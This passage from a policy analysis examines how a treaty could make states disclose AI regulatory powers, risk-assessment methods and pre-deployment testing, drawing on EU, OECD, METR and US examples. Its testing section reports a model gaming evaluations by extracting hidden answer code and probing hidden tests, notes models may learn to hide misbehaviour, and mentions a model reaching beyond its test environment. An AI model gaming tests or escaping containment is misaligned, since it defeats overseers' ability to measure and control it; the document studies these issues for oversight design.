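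Resources are harder to compare than powers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. That figure excludes outside help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a contract to help the office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems, according to Schwab and colleagues, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions a new scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the task force that became its institute. A staff count for one body and a funding figure for the other don't show which is better equipped. If a treaty asked about resources, it would need one unit, such as full-time technical staff working on frontier models on a given date, and a rule on whether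 to count contractors.

### What happened when the EU told states to name a body

The AI Act offers a test of the simplest possible requirement, naming a responsible agency. It gave each member state until 2 August 2025 to designate at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on sale, and one notifying authority, which oversees the organisations that certify them. These national bodies police AI systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so states' compliance with this deadline is evidence about naming agencies but not about frontier safety.

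*Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that, one week before the deadline, most states were behind. A month after the deadline, the European Commission's official list included seven of the 27 states, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted eight in March. By November, sixteen states were still late, six with no authority and ten with only provisional choices, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos. The Commission can take states to court for such delays, which is stronger enforcement than most treaties provide.

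The trackers also differ on which states have complied. In April, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* had no entry for Denmark or Finland. But the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the act, found that Denmark's law naming its authorities had been in force since August 2025 and Finland's since January 2026. The Commission listed Latvia's consumer protection centre without marking the choice as pending, but the institute found only a ministry report suggesting it. Hungary appointed a minister by decree in 2025, yet the November report lists it among the six states with no authority.

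These sources may all be accurate, because they may count different steps as designation. A government can announce an agency, propose it in a bill, establish it in law or notify Brussels of it. A treaty could avoid the confusion with a form on which states report whether the body's mandate is in force, proposed or absent, and from what date.

Even where states did comply, readers can learn little about their policies from the agencies' names. Cyprus gave all three roles, including point of contact, to its communications commissioner, while Ireland spread market surveillance across fifteen existing bodies. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency and Hungary a minister. Poland plans a new central regulator, which Króliński writes in *The AI Act's enforcement gap* sets it apart from almost every other member state. Yet the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities in every member state broadly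 the same powers, including access to documents, data sets and source code. A list of names alone would therefore obscure that the 27 states have largely the same policy.

States did better at a related duty under the act, listing the existing public bodies that protect fundamental rights. All 27 had done so by June 2026, though the deadline was November 2024. Hungary and Latvia each listed one body, and Belgium, Germany and Spain each listed twenty. Listing existing bodies is evidently easier than giving a body new powers, which can require a vote in parliament. Germany's draft law still had to pass both chambers in June. A disclosure treaty would require only the easier task, since a state with no agency could write "none", so states would probably comply sooner than the long delays in the EU suggest.

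### Asking for powers first

It would be better to ask each state which body can, without a frontier developer's consent, demand information, test a model, block its release, withdraw it or impose a fine. The state would name a body for each power or write "none". South Korea would then name its ministry for fines instead of its institute. France would name the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models, because the EU holds the power over them.

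Naming an agency is still useful, because a foreign ministry that learns of a dangerous model needs someone to call immediately, and a legal citation doesn't provide that. But a contact point and a responsible agency are separate items to disclose, since the contact needn't work for the body that can impose fines.

### Powers that nobody uses

Agencies may never use the powers they list. The first months of enforcement in Brussels only partly support this worry. The AI Office promptly sent requests for information in August, and Mondaq reports that one set concerned safety, including model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are inadequate, the office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. But Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

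A treaty could require states to report how many times each body used each of its powers in the past year. These counts would show which regulators are active better than descriptions of their missions would. They would need to cover only safety duties, because including the August requests about training data would make the AI Office look more active on safety than it was. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received the safety requests, but it could report a count without naming them.

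A report of zero fines would be hard to interpret. The agency might be idle, the developers it supervises might be obeying the law, or it might have settled everything in private meetings. Help Net Security quotes an executive at the software company Veeam who expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, so a form that counted only fines could make an active regulator look inactive. The form should at least show the number of developers the agency supervises beside the number of fines, since zero fines among two companies is much less informative than zero among forty.

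Japan presents the opposite problem. If officials there can get compliance through guidance and purchasing, a list of legal powers and a count of formal orders will both understate what the government can do. Japan can explain this in the optional note beside its answer of "none". Foreign readers may not believe the explanation, but they can ask about it at the next review.

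## Risk assessment methods: what existing reporting forms have yielded

A regulator that can block a model still needs a way to judge whether the model is dangerous. A state might define an unacceptable level of danger and specify how developers must test for it, or it might leave both to the developers. States don't yet describe these methods on a common form, but AI companies have answered several sets of common questions about their own methods. Their answers are only indirect evidence for designing a treaty, because they concern what companies do, not what governments require, but they show which questions get answers that readers can tell apart.

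### Thirty-nine questions for AI companies

The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that December. In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire to monitor how companies apply the code. Its seven sections cover how companies identify risks, manage risks and security, publish information about their systems, govern themselves and handle incidents, label AI-generated content, invest in safety research, and support wider human interests. One stated aim was to make companies' safety measures comparable, but the questions were open-ended and companies could answer at any length.

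*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the main outside study of the exercise, reports that 24 organisations had filed reports by late November 2025. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now gives 25 for the first round. Nine of the 24 were Japanese and seven American. The filers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as telephone companies, a tiny German consultancy and a South Korean school. Meta and xAI did not file. Microsoft's report ran to 60 pages, the school's to 14 and Anthropic's to ten.

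The questionnaire fit some respondents poorly. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections "not applicable" because it deploys no advanced AI systems, yet its 43-page report was the second longest. A state that hosts no frontier developer could also end up filing a long report unless the treaty let it stop after its first answer of "none".

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat confirms that a company is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but doesn't verify the substance of the answers. Companies vouch for the accuracy of their own answers, and the OECD can remove them from its list if those answers turn out to be false.

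### Why the answers were hard to compare

The OECD's analysis of 20 reports describes the companies fairly well as a group. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, many companies use red teaming, which means attacking their own models to find weaknesses. Larger technology firms concentrate on risks to society as a whole, and developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. But a customer choosing between two of these companies needs to know how they differ, and the OECD concedes that comparability is sometimes limited.

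One reason is that companies reported on different things. According to Bogen and colleagues, thirteen described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with information about particular models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, meaning companies that put AI systems to use. Slides from EMA Lab, University of Tokyo (2025), describe the same confusion, along with uncertainty among companies about whether they were writing for governments, clients or the public.

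The wording of the questions also mattered. Many were phrased as "Does your organization do X?", and companies tended to answer in general terms. On privacy, for instance, they reported having policies but gave little detail about how they kept personal information out of training data or a model's answers. Even a yes-or-no question produces a useful answer only if it is about a specific practice.

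Most companies didn't distinguish measures already in place from those they were planning or trying out. They described red teaming but seldom gave error rates or test scores. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, sometimes in place of an answer. A linked page can change after the company files, making it hard to tell what the company claimed at the time. States could avoid this by citing dated legal texts.

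Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some companies that faced intense public scrutiny and had ample resources to reply gave less detail than others and pointed readers to documents they had already published. Governments with the most developed AI policies might do the same, since they have the most material to link to and the most to lose from a precise answer.

Several participants strongly objected to a draft scoring system that researchers presented at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*. They feared that simple rankings would discourage companies from taking part. But participants also asked the OECD for structured response options, so some of them seem to have disliked scoring more than a tighter form. Bogen and colleagues suspect that others would also resist closer comparison if it exposed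 gaps in their practices.

The OECD has since revised the questionnaire, launching version 2.0 on 28 May (OECD, 2026). The new version is simpler and more structured, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and RATP, the Paris transport operator. Separating the roles should remove one source of confusion, but it won't make companies say which measures are already in place. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September for its next review. Any improvement will be hard to attribute to the new questions alone, because many of the companies will be reporting for the first time.

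### What companies put in their safety policies

A second set of disclosures began at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) are more specific than the Hiroshima questions. Each company agrees to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and say what it will do if a model reaches one. It also agrees to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

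Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve and records which of them contain each of nine elements.

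| Element | Policies that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 of 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 of 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 of 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 of 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |
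| Efforts to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 of 12 |

All twelve companies would answer yes if asked whether their policies include accountability, but only eight would answer yes if asked whether their policies say when development must stop. These counts predate the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, and they show only whether a policy includes an element, not how demanding that element is.

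METR also lists the dangers that each policy covers. Eleven of the twelve policies mention biological or chemical weapons, and at least ten mention cyberattacks. Only six mention models that automate AI research, and three mention loss of control or misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Cohere's list is unlike the others and includes child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Some labels need interpretation. Microsoft, for example, puts automated AI research under "advanced autonomy", so a reader who searched only for the more common term would miss it.

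The thresholds are much harder to compare. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry applies when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Its "Critical" threshold covers highly dangerous new threats, or models that can complete the whole process without human intervention. Microsoft rates a model "critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person making a known weapon. The same model could therefore be "high" under OpenAI's policy and "critical" under Microsoft's, even if both companies agreed about what it can do. The policies also don't attach numbers to words such as "meaningful" and "significant", though METR notes that xAI and Magic rely more heavily than most on scores in standard tests.

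A form that asked only for a threshold's name would therefore mislead readers. The consequences of reaching a threshold are easier to compare. At OpenAI, a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Readers can understand that difference without knowing exactly how much help counts as meaningful.

### A hundred narrower questions

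Unlike the Hiroshima questionnaire, the Foundation Model Transparency Index divides transparency into 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six.

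IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Some of this gap reflects effort, since companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company can earn the point for disclosing its risk thresholds even if they are far too lax.

Companies were least forthcoming about training data, training compute, how people use their models and what effects the models have. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model but gave no figure in 2025. Companies usually published the results of risk evaluations, but often without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on those questions can score well by reproducing memorized answers.

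A narrow question makes it easier to see when a company has avoided answering, though it can't force the company to answer. If a company is asked how much compute it used and writes three paragraphs about efficiency, everyone can see that the number is missing. The same paragraphs might pass as a full answer if the question were how the company manages risk. Narrow questions should also make it easier to see when a government has avoided answering.

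### Model reports under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises the steps in the code's safety chapter. A developer identifies the systemic risks of its model and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm. It evaluates the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The developer reports the results to the AI Office and monitors the model after release to decide whether its model report needs an update.

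The Code is especially precise about risk levels, which it calls tiers. According to the text that METR reproduces, developers must define measurable tiers for each risk in terms of what the model can do, though they may add other measures. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached. Otherwise, a developer could end its scale at its model's current level, which would leave no warning of anything worse.

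A reader of a report under the Code can check whether it contains a risk tier, a way to measure it and a decision. Few Hiroshima answers would allow this check. But each developer still chooses its own tiers, so two developers may both submit complete reports while accepting very different risks. The Code also gives the AI Office unredacted access to each developer's framework, but doesn't give the general public the same access.

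California's SB 53 does more to inform the public but is less specific. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for catastrophic risk. Because the clause requires only a description, not measurable thresholds, it is close to an open question. A developer could comply with a number or a page of general principles.

### Questions that separated the companies

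The table groups some of these questions by the answers they received. METR and Wan's team found many of the answers in published documents, while the Hiroshima companies answered the questions themselves.

| Question | Answers | Could readers tell companies apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers does the policy cover? | Lists with clear differences | Yes, if the labels have fixed meanings |
| Does it say when development must stop? | Eight yes, four no | Yes |
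| Does it set a capability threshold? | Nine yes, three no | Yes, but not how strict the threshold is |
| How much compute did training take? | A number or nothing | Yes, and a missing number is obvious |
| Are there accountability arrangements? | Twelve yes | No |
| Does the company protect privacy? | General statements about policies | Hardly |
| How does it manage risk? | Broad accounts that mix plans with practice | Hardly |

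The useful questions all concern something definite, such as a named danger, an event or a quantity. This supports using fixed-form questions, but less strongly than the table might suggest. As with the 1540 matrices, one team classified every policy in METR's comparison, which probably made the answers more consistent. Nobody has asked the same companies open and fixed versions of the same question.

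### Five questions about a state's method

Companies and states may also be vague for different reasons. A company may want to protect trade secrets or avoid alarming clients. A government's rules are usually public, so it has less to hide, but it may keep the wording broad to leave its regulators some discretion. The Hiroshima filers also reported voluntarily, whereas a treaty would require answers from reluctant states as well. The evidence from companies is therefore more useful for wording questions than for predicting how honestly governments would answer them.

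States also need to be asked who sets the level of risk that triggers action. A company can report its own level, but a state may leave each developer to set one. Suppose State D sets a level for biological and cyber risks and bans the release of any model that reaches it, while State E tells developers to choose their own dangers and levels and publish what they chose. Answers to the five questions in the table would show this difference.

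| Question and possible answers | State D | State E |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers must developers assess? (Fixed list, "other", "developer chooses" or "none") | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | Developer chooses |
| What must happen when a model reaches a defined level of risk? (Safeguards, no release, halt to development, other or "nothing required") | No release | Nothing required |
| Who sets the level, and must it be measurable? (Law, regulator, developer or "none"; yes or no) | Regulator; yes | Developer; no |
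| What evidence must the assessment include? (Developer's tests, outside tests, written argument, named standard or "not specified") | Outside tests | Not specified |
| Must anyone outside the developer review the assessment? (No, or yes with the reviewer named) | Yes, a public laboratory | No |

If the treaty asked each state only to "describe your approach to risk", States D and E could both reply, without lying, that they take a proportionate, evidence-based approach in which developers identify and reduce severe risks. A ministry deciding whether to accept models already cleared abroad would then have no reason to treat the two states differently. With the five answers, the ministry would know that clearance in State D involved an outside check and that State E issued no clearance.

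The EU's Code and SB 53 both let developers set their own levels, but only the Code requires those levels to be measurable. The answer to who sets the levels would be "developer" for both, so a separate question covers measurability. The EU should also mark the Code as voluntary, for the same reason that it should mark its compute guidelines as non-binding.

Bogen and colleagues suggest further questions that would make company reports more informative, including whether safety teams are independent of product teams and whether the board oversees risk. These questions suit companies better than states, but a government that requires independent safety teams or board oversight could mention it in its optional note.

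Readers can't tell from five short answers whether a method works. State D's laboratory might run poor tests, and some of State E's developers might hold themselves to stricter levels than State D does. Where developers set the levels, a link to their published frameworks would help readers judge how strict those levels are, but comparing them would be as difficult as comparing OpenAI's "High" with Microsoft's.

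### Is the science too unsettled for a fixed list?

Some governments will object that nobody yet knows how to assess frontier AI risks well, so a fixed list of questions would lock in today's mistakes. There is good evidence that methods are changing. The Seoul commitments let companies change their approach because of the "evolving state of the science", and Microsoft's policy uses qualitative thresholds partly for the same reason. The OECD revised its questionnaire after fifteen months, partly to cover AI agents, and the transparency index's indicators changed substantially after two editions.

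This would be a strong objection to a treaty that prescribed a method. But a state can report who sets the risk level without claiming that anyone has found the right one, and a state that has deliberately left the choice of evidence open can accurately answer "not specified". Under the Seoul commitments, scientific uncertainty also doesn't excuse companies from disclosure. A company that changes its approach must publish the change and explain why.

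The objection applies more strongly to the answer options. A list of dangers written in 2022 might have left out automated AI research, and a list written now will probably omit something that will matter in a few years. An "other" box, like the one for coverage triggers, would let states report a new danger before the parties add it to the list.

Frequent changes to the reporting form would make it harder to follow a state's policy over time. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers had also changed many of the indicators, so the fall can't be attributed entirely to companies becoming more secretive. A treaty could limit this problem by keeping the five questions stable and revising only the options beneath them. The options for evidence would probably need revision first, because developers and regulators are still working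 out which tests to trust.

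## Pre-deployment testing: what tests reveal about the details that matter

A government that writes "we test models before release" in its national statement tells readers very little. The test might be a few hours of questions from the developer's own staff or several weeks of attempts by a public laboratory to get past the model's safeguards, and a bad result might stop the release or change nothing. Recent tests help show which of these details matter, because testers sometimes changed one and got a very different result.

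### Joint tests by public institutes

Most of the evidence on how governments test models together comes from a network of public evaluation bodies. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. The members have published three joint exercises, meant more to improve their methods than to clear particular models for release.

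The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran a pilot test in November 2024. They tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its use of several languages. They reported that small differences in method could affect the results.

The second exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the language tests, with participants from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The tests covered two openly available models in ten languages, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*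 (2026), covers how well the models' safeguards held and how reliable the evaluators were. Both human reviewers and a language model judged the answers, and they did not always agree. If a state reports that 5% of a model's answers were unsafe, readers need to know which language the test used and whether humans or a language model judged the answers.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* names nine participants, which do not include the United States. Only three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Because members did different work, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) separates designing a test from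 running the model when it classifies each member's role in the three exercises. A state could truthfully claim to have "taken part in testing" a model that its institute never ran.

The same paper, dated November 2026, found no later exercise by the network, but two members have followed up on the third exercise. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) describes how it and its South Korean counterpart tested whether agents expose sensitive data during routine work, when nobody is attacking them. It warns that automated and human judges may differ because they see a task and its context differently. If a manager asked an agent to tell the team that a colleague is away, and the agent mentioned her medical appointment, one judge might record a completed task and another a leak.

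These exercises are better at identifying which details can matter than at showing how much they matter. Two 2026 tests of OpenAI models give clearer numbers.

### One model, two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it can remember between moves. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

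The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

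The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored on a different harness, the Standard one. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol, rather than the thirteen times those reports implied. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations also greatly improved that model's score.

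Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. It plans to label and publish both results. A safety regulator would usually care more about the adapter result, since a criminal would use whatever set-up worked best. If a state required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80%, whether Astra needed them would depend on which harness was used.

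The gap may be unusually large because it was measured on puzzle games rather than a safety test. A harness that manages memory should matter less when a model answers one chemistry question at a time. But many abilities that worry governments, such as carrying out a long cyberattack, also depend on keeping track of earlier steps.

### One set of attempts, three scores

In the second case, the testers changed only the scoring. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon" on software tasks. This is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model can run.

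Sol often cheated, by METR's definition. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it built its submissions so that they revealed information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
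| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this may understate what the model can do, since finding a way around a test takes some skill. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

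METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research. That seems reasonable, but another tester with the same data might have reached a different conclusion. A state's policy therefore has to specify both who runs the test and who interprets the evidence.

The terms of METR's access matter too. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a version without its usual guardrails, showed it the model's raw reasoning, and told it about incidents inside the company. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked any that depended on non-public information. It also warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal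 oversight. Describing the model as "tested by an independent organisation" would be accurate but would omit OpenAI's control over publication.

### What a government can reasonably state

A national statement need only say who chooses the test method and whether the method must accompany the result. The harness and scoring rule belong beside each published score, perhaps in the standardised format that the Paris Declaration promises. Both depend on the model and the benchmark, so a ministry that included them in its statement would have to revise it constantly, and most governments leave these choices to the tester anyway.

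States' testing rules would differ. One government might let developers choose their own methods and report a single score. Another might let a public institute choose the methods, and require every report to give the harness, the scoring rule and the result under the strongest set-up tried. This reporting requirement would probably change some companies' practice, because several of the company policies in METR's comparison don't mention efforts to bring out a model's full capabilities.

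### Arrangements in force

The United States has two overlapping arrangements for government testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the new agreements were signed on 5 May 2026 and cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Without access to such models, a tester might learn only that a model refuses dangerous requests, not what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.

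An executive order of 2 June then created a voluntary review of the models most capable in cybersecurity. The order provides for about a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government can't approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

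The EU's AI Office, whose enforcement powers began in August 2026, can evaluate a model if it can't tell from a developer's documents whether the developer has complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code, but it doesn't have to test a model before release.

The table sets these arrangements beside Britain's voluntary tests and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September.

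| Detail | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI agreements | US order of June 2026 | EU AI Office | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | Agreed with the developer | Before release, and again after it | Before release of models with strong cyber abilities | Doubt about compliance, or a possible systemic risk | None: controls run through training and deployment |
| Tester | The institute | CAISI | Federal agencies | The office or experts it appoints | Company team and outside auditor |
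| Legal basis | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary for companies | Binding law | Voluntary |
| Access | Agreed with the developer | Can include models without safeguards | Early access to the model | Interface, source code or other technical means | Not specified |
| Time allowed | No legal minimum | No legal minimum | About 30 days | Set in each request | Not specified |
| After a bad result | No power to act | No power to act | No power to block release | Fixes, restriction, withdrawal or a fine | The company fixes the problem and its board oversees |
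| Publication | Some findings | No legal duty | No known duty | No general duty to publish results | No duty |

A disclosure form needs to cover both what triggers a government's tests and what consequences can follow. If governments had to disclose only whether they test models before release, the United States could answer "yes" and the EU might have to answer "not necessarily". Readers would probably conclude that the United States had the stricter policy, even though the EU is the only government in the table that can punish a developer or remove a model from the market. The EU's tests, however, may come after a model has caused harm.

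### Audits and the White House accord

The accord adds a further complication because its outside auditors would mainly examine the companies' controls, not the models. It has four layers: each company monitors its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the monitoring and checks work, and an independent board committee receives the reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord names no auditors and sets no technical standards for what they should test.

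An audit and a model test can give opposite results. A developer might follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model because the procedures are too lax, or it might ignore half of them and release a harmless model. A government that reports an "independent evaluation" should therefore say whether the evaluator examines the model, the company's controls or both.

The wording of the accord is weak even for a voluntary document. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies objects that the signatories merely "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" only when promising to hold regular meetings. According to PYMNTS, the signatories don't have to publish the audit results. Londono (2026) observes in *The Joint Commitment on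 Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that companies also choose their own auditors, who need no licence. As a possible means of enforcement, he suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that break their public promises.

The signatories have since become a little more specific. At their meeting with officials on 3 December, besides the deadlines for auditors and minimum standards, they said they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, CNA reported. Illinois has put audits of frontier developers into law, in SB 315. If a US national statement mentioned only "independent audits", readers could not tell whether the audits were a legal duty or a promise.

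### Evaluators inside the company

Some developers have also offered to let outsiders work inside their companies. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and internal use instead of receiving it a few weeks before release. That would address a limitation METR identifies in its report on Sol. Training away visible misbehaviour may only teach a model to hide it, and METR says a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't rule this out because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

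Sources disagree about whether the White House accord includes such evaluators. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that the companies committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle. But National Law Review and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mention only an external auditor or evaluator when they describe the four layers. Sanger may have had the companies' separate pledges in mind. A national statement that cited the text of each commitment would settle the question.

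Sanger compares the idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. The comparison makes the pledges look stronger than they are, because a nuclear operator doesn't hire its own inspectors. An embedded evaluator whom the company selects and can dismiss is less free to report bad news. The pledges also give no government the power to act on an evaluator's findings. A form should therefore cover who chooses the tester and whether the tester can report to the regulator or the public without the developer's consent.

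### What counts as deployment

"Before deployment" can refer to very different dates. Suppose a company starts to use a new model internally on 10 March, gives it to selected customers on 1 May and releases it to the public on 1 June. Three states all require a test before deployment:

| State | What it means by deployment | Internal use allowed before the test |
|---|---|---|
| F | Public release | 83 days |
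| G | First use by any customer | 52 days |
| H | First use inside the company | None |

During those 83 days, the model might write the company's software, run experiments or help train its successor. A copy stolen in that time would be as dangerous as one stolen after release.

Existing laws already define deployment differently. California's SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when this is mainly for development or evaluation. Use by the developer's own staff is therefore not deployment, though the largest developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In the EU, some internal use counts as placing a model on the market. Officials in the two places could both write "before deployment" without noticing that they meant different things. Instead of using the word, a treaty form should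 offer a list of events: first internal use, first access to outside systems, release to selected customers and public release.

First access to outside systems belongs on the list because of accidents during testing, like the one that reached Hugging Face. Meta has also disclosed that a model reached beyond its test environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Requiring more tests could even make such accidents more likely. The form should include a separate question on whether developers must contain their models during training and testing. The accord's first layer would be relevant to that question because it covers training as well as deployment, though it is voluntary.

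A test before first internal use has a drawback too. Developers improve a model continuously, so the version they test in March may differ a good deal from the one they release in June. State H would need a second test to cover the released version, so the form should let a state select more than one event.

### Nine questions about testing

The rows of the earlier table could serve as questions with a few additions:

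1. Which events require a test?
2. Who tests, and who chooses the tester?
3. Does the tester examine the model, the developer's controls or both?
4. Which legal provision applies, and is it binding?
5. What access must the developer give?
6. What is the minimum time for the test?
7. What must happen after a bad result, and who decides?
8. Who chooses the test method, and must the method accompany the result?
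9. Can the tester publish or report to a regulator without the developer's consent?

A state with several testing arrangements would need to answer these questions separately for each. If the United States, for example, gave one set of answers for both CAISI's agreements and the accord, it would make one of them look stronger or weaker than it is.

If negotiators find nine questions too many, the one about minimum testing time is the easiest to give up. A tester may learn less from thirty days with a model that refuses every dangerous request than from a week with the safeguards removed, so the length of testing means little unless states also disclose what access the tester had. The questions about what triggers testing, who does it and what happens after a bad result should stay, because a foreign regulator needs all three answers to rely on another state's tests.

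### Keeping dangerous details secret

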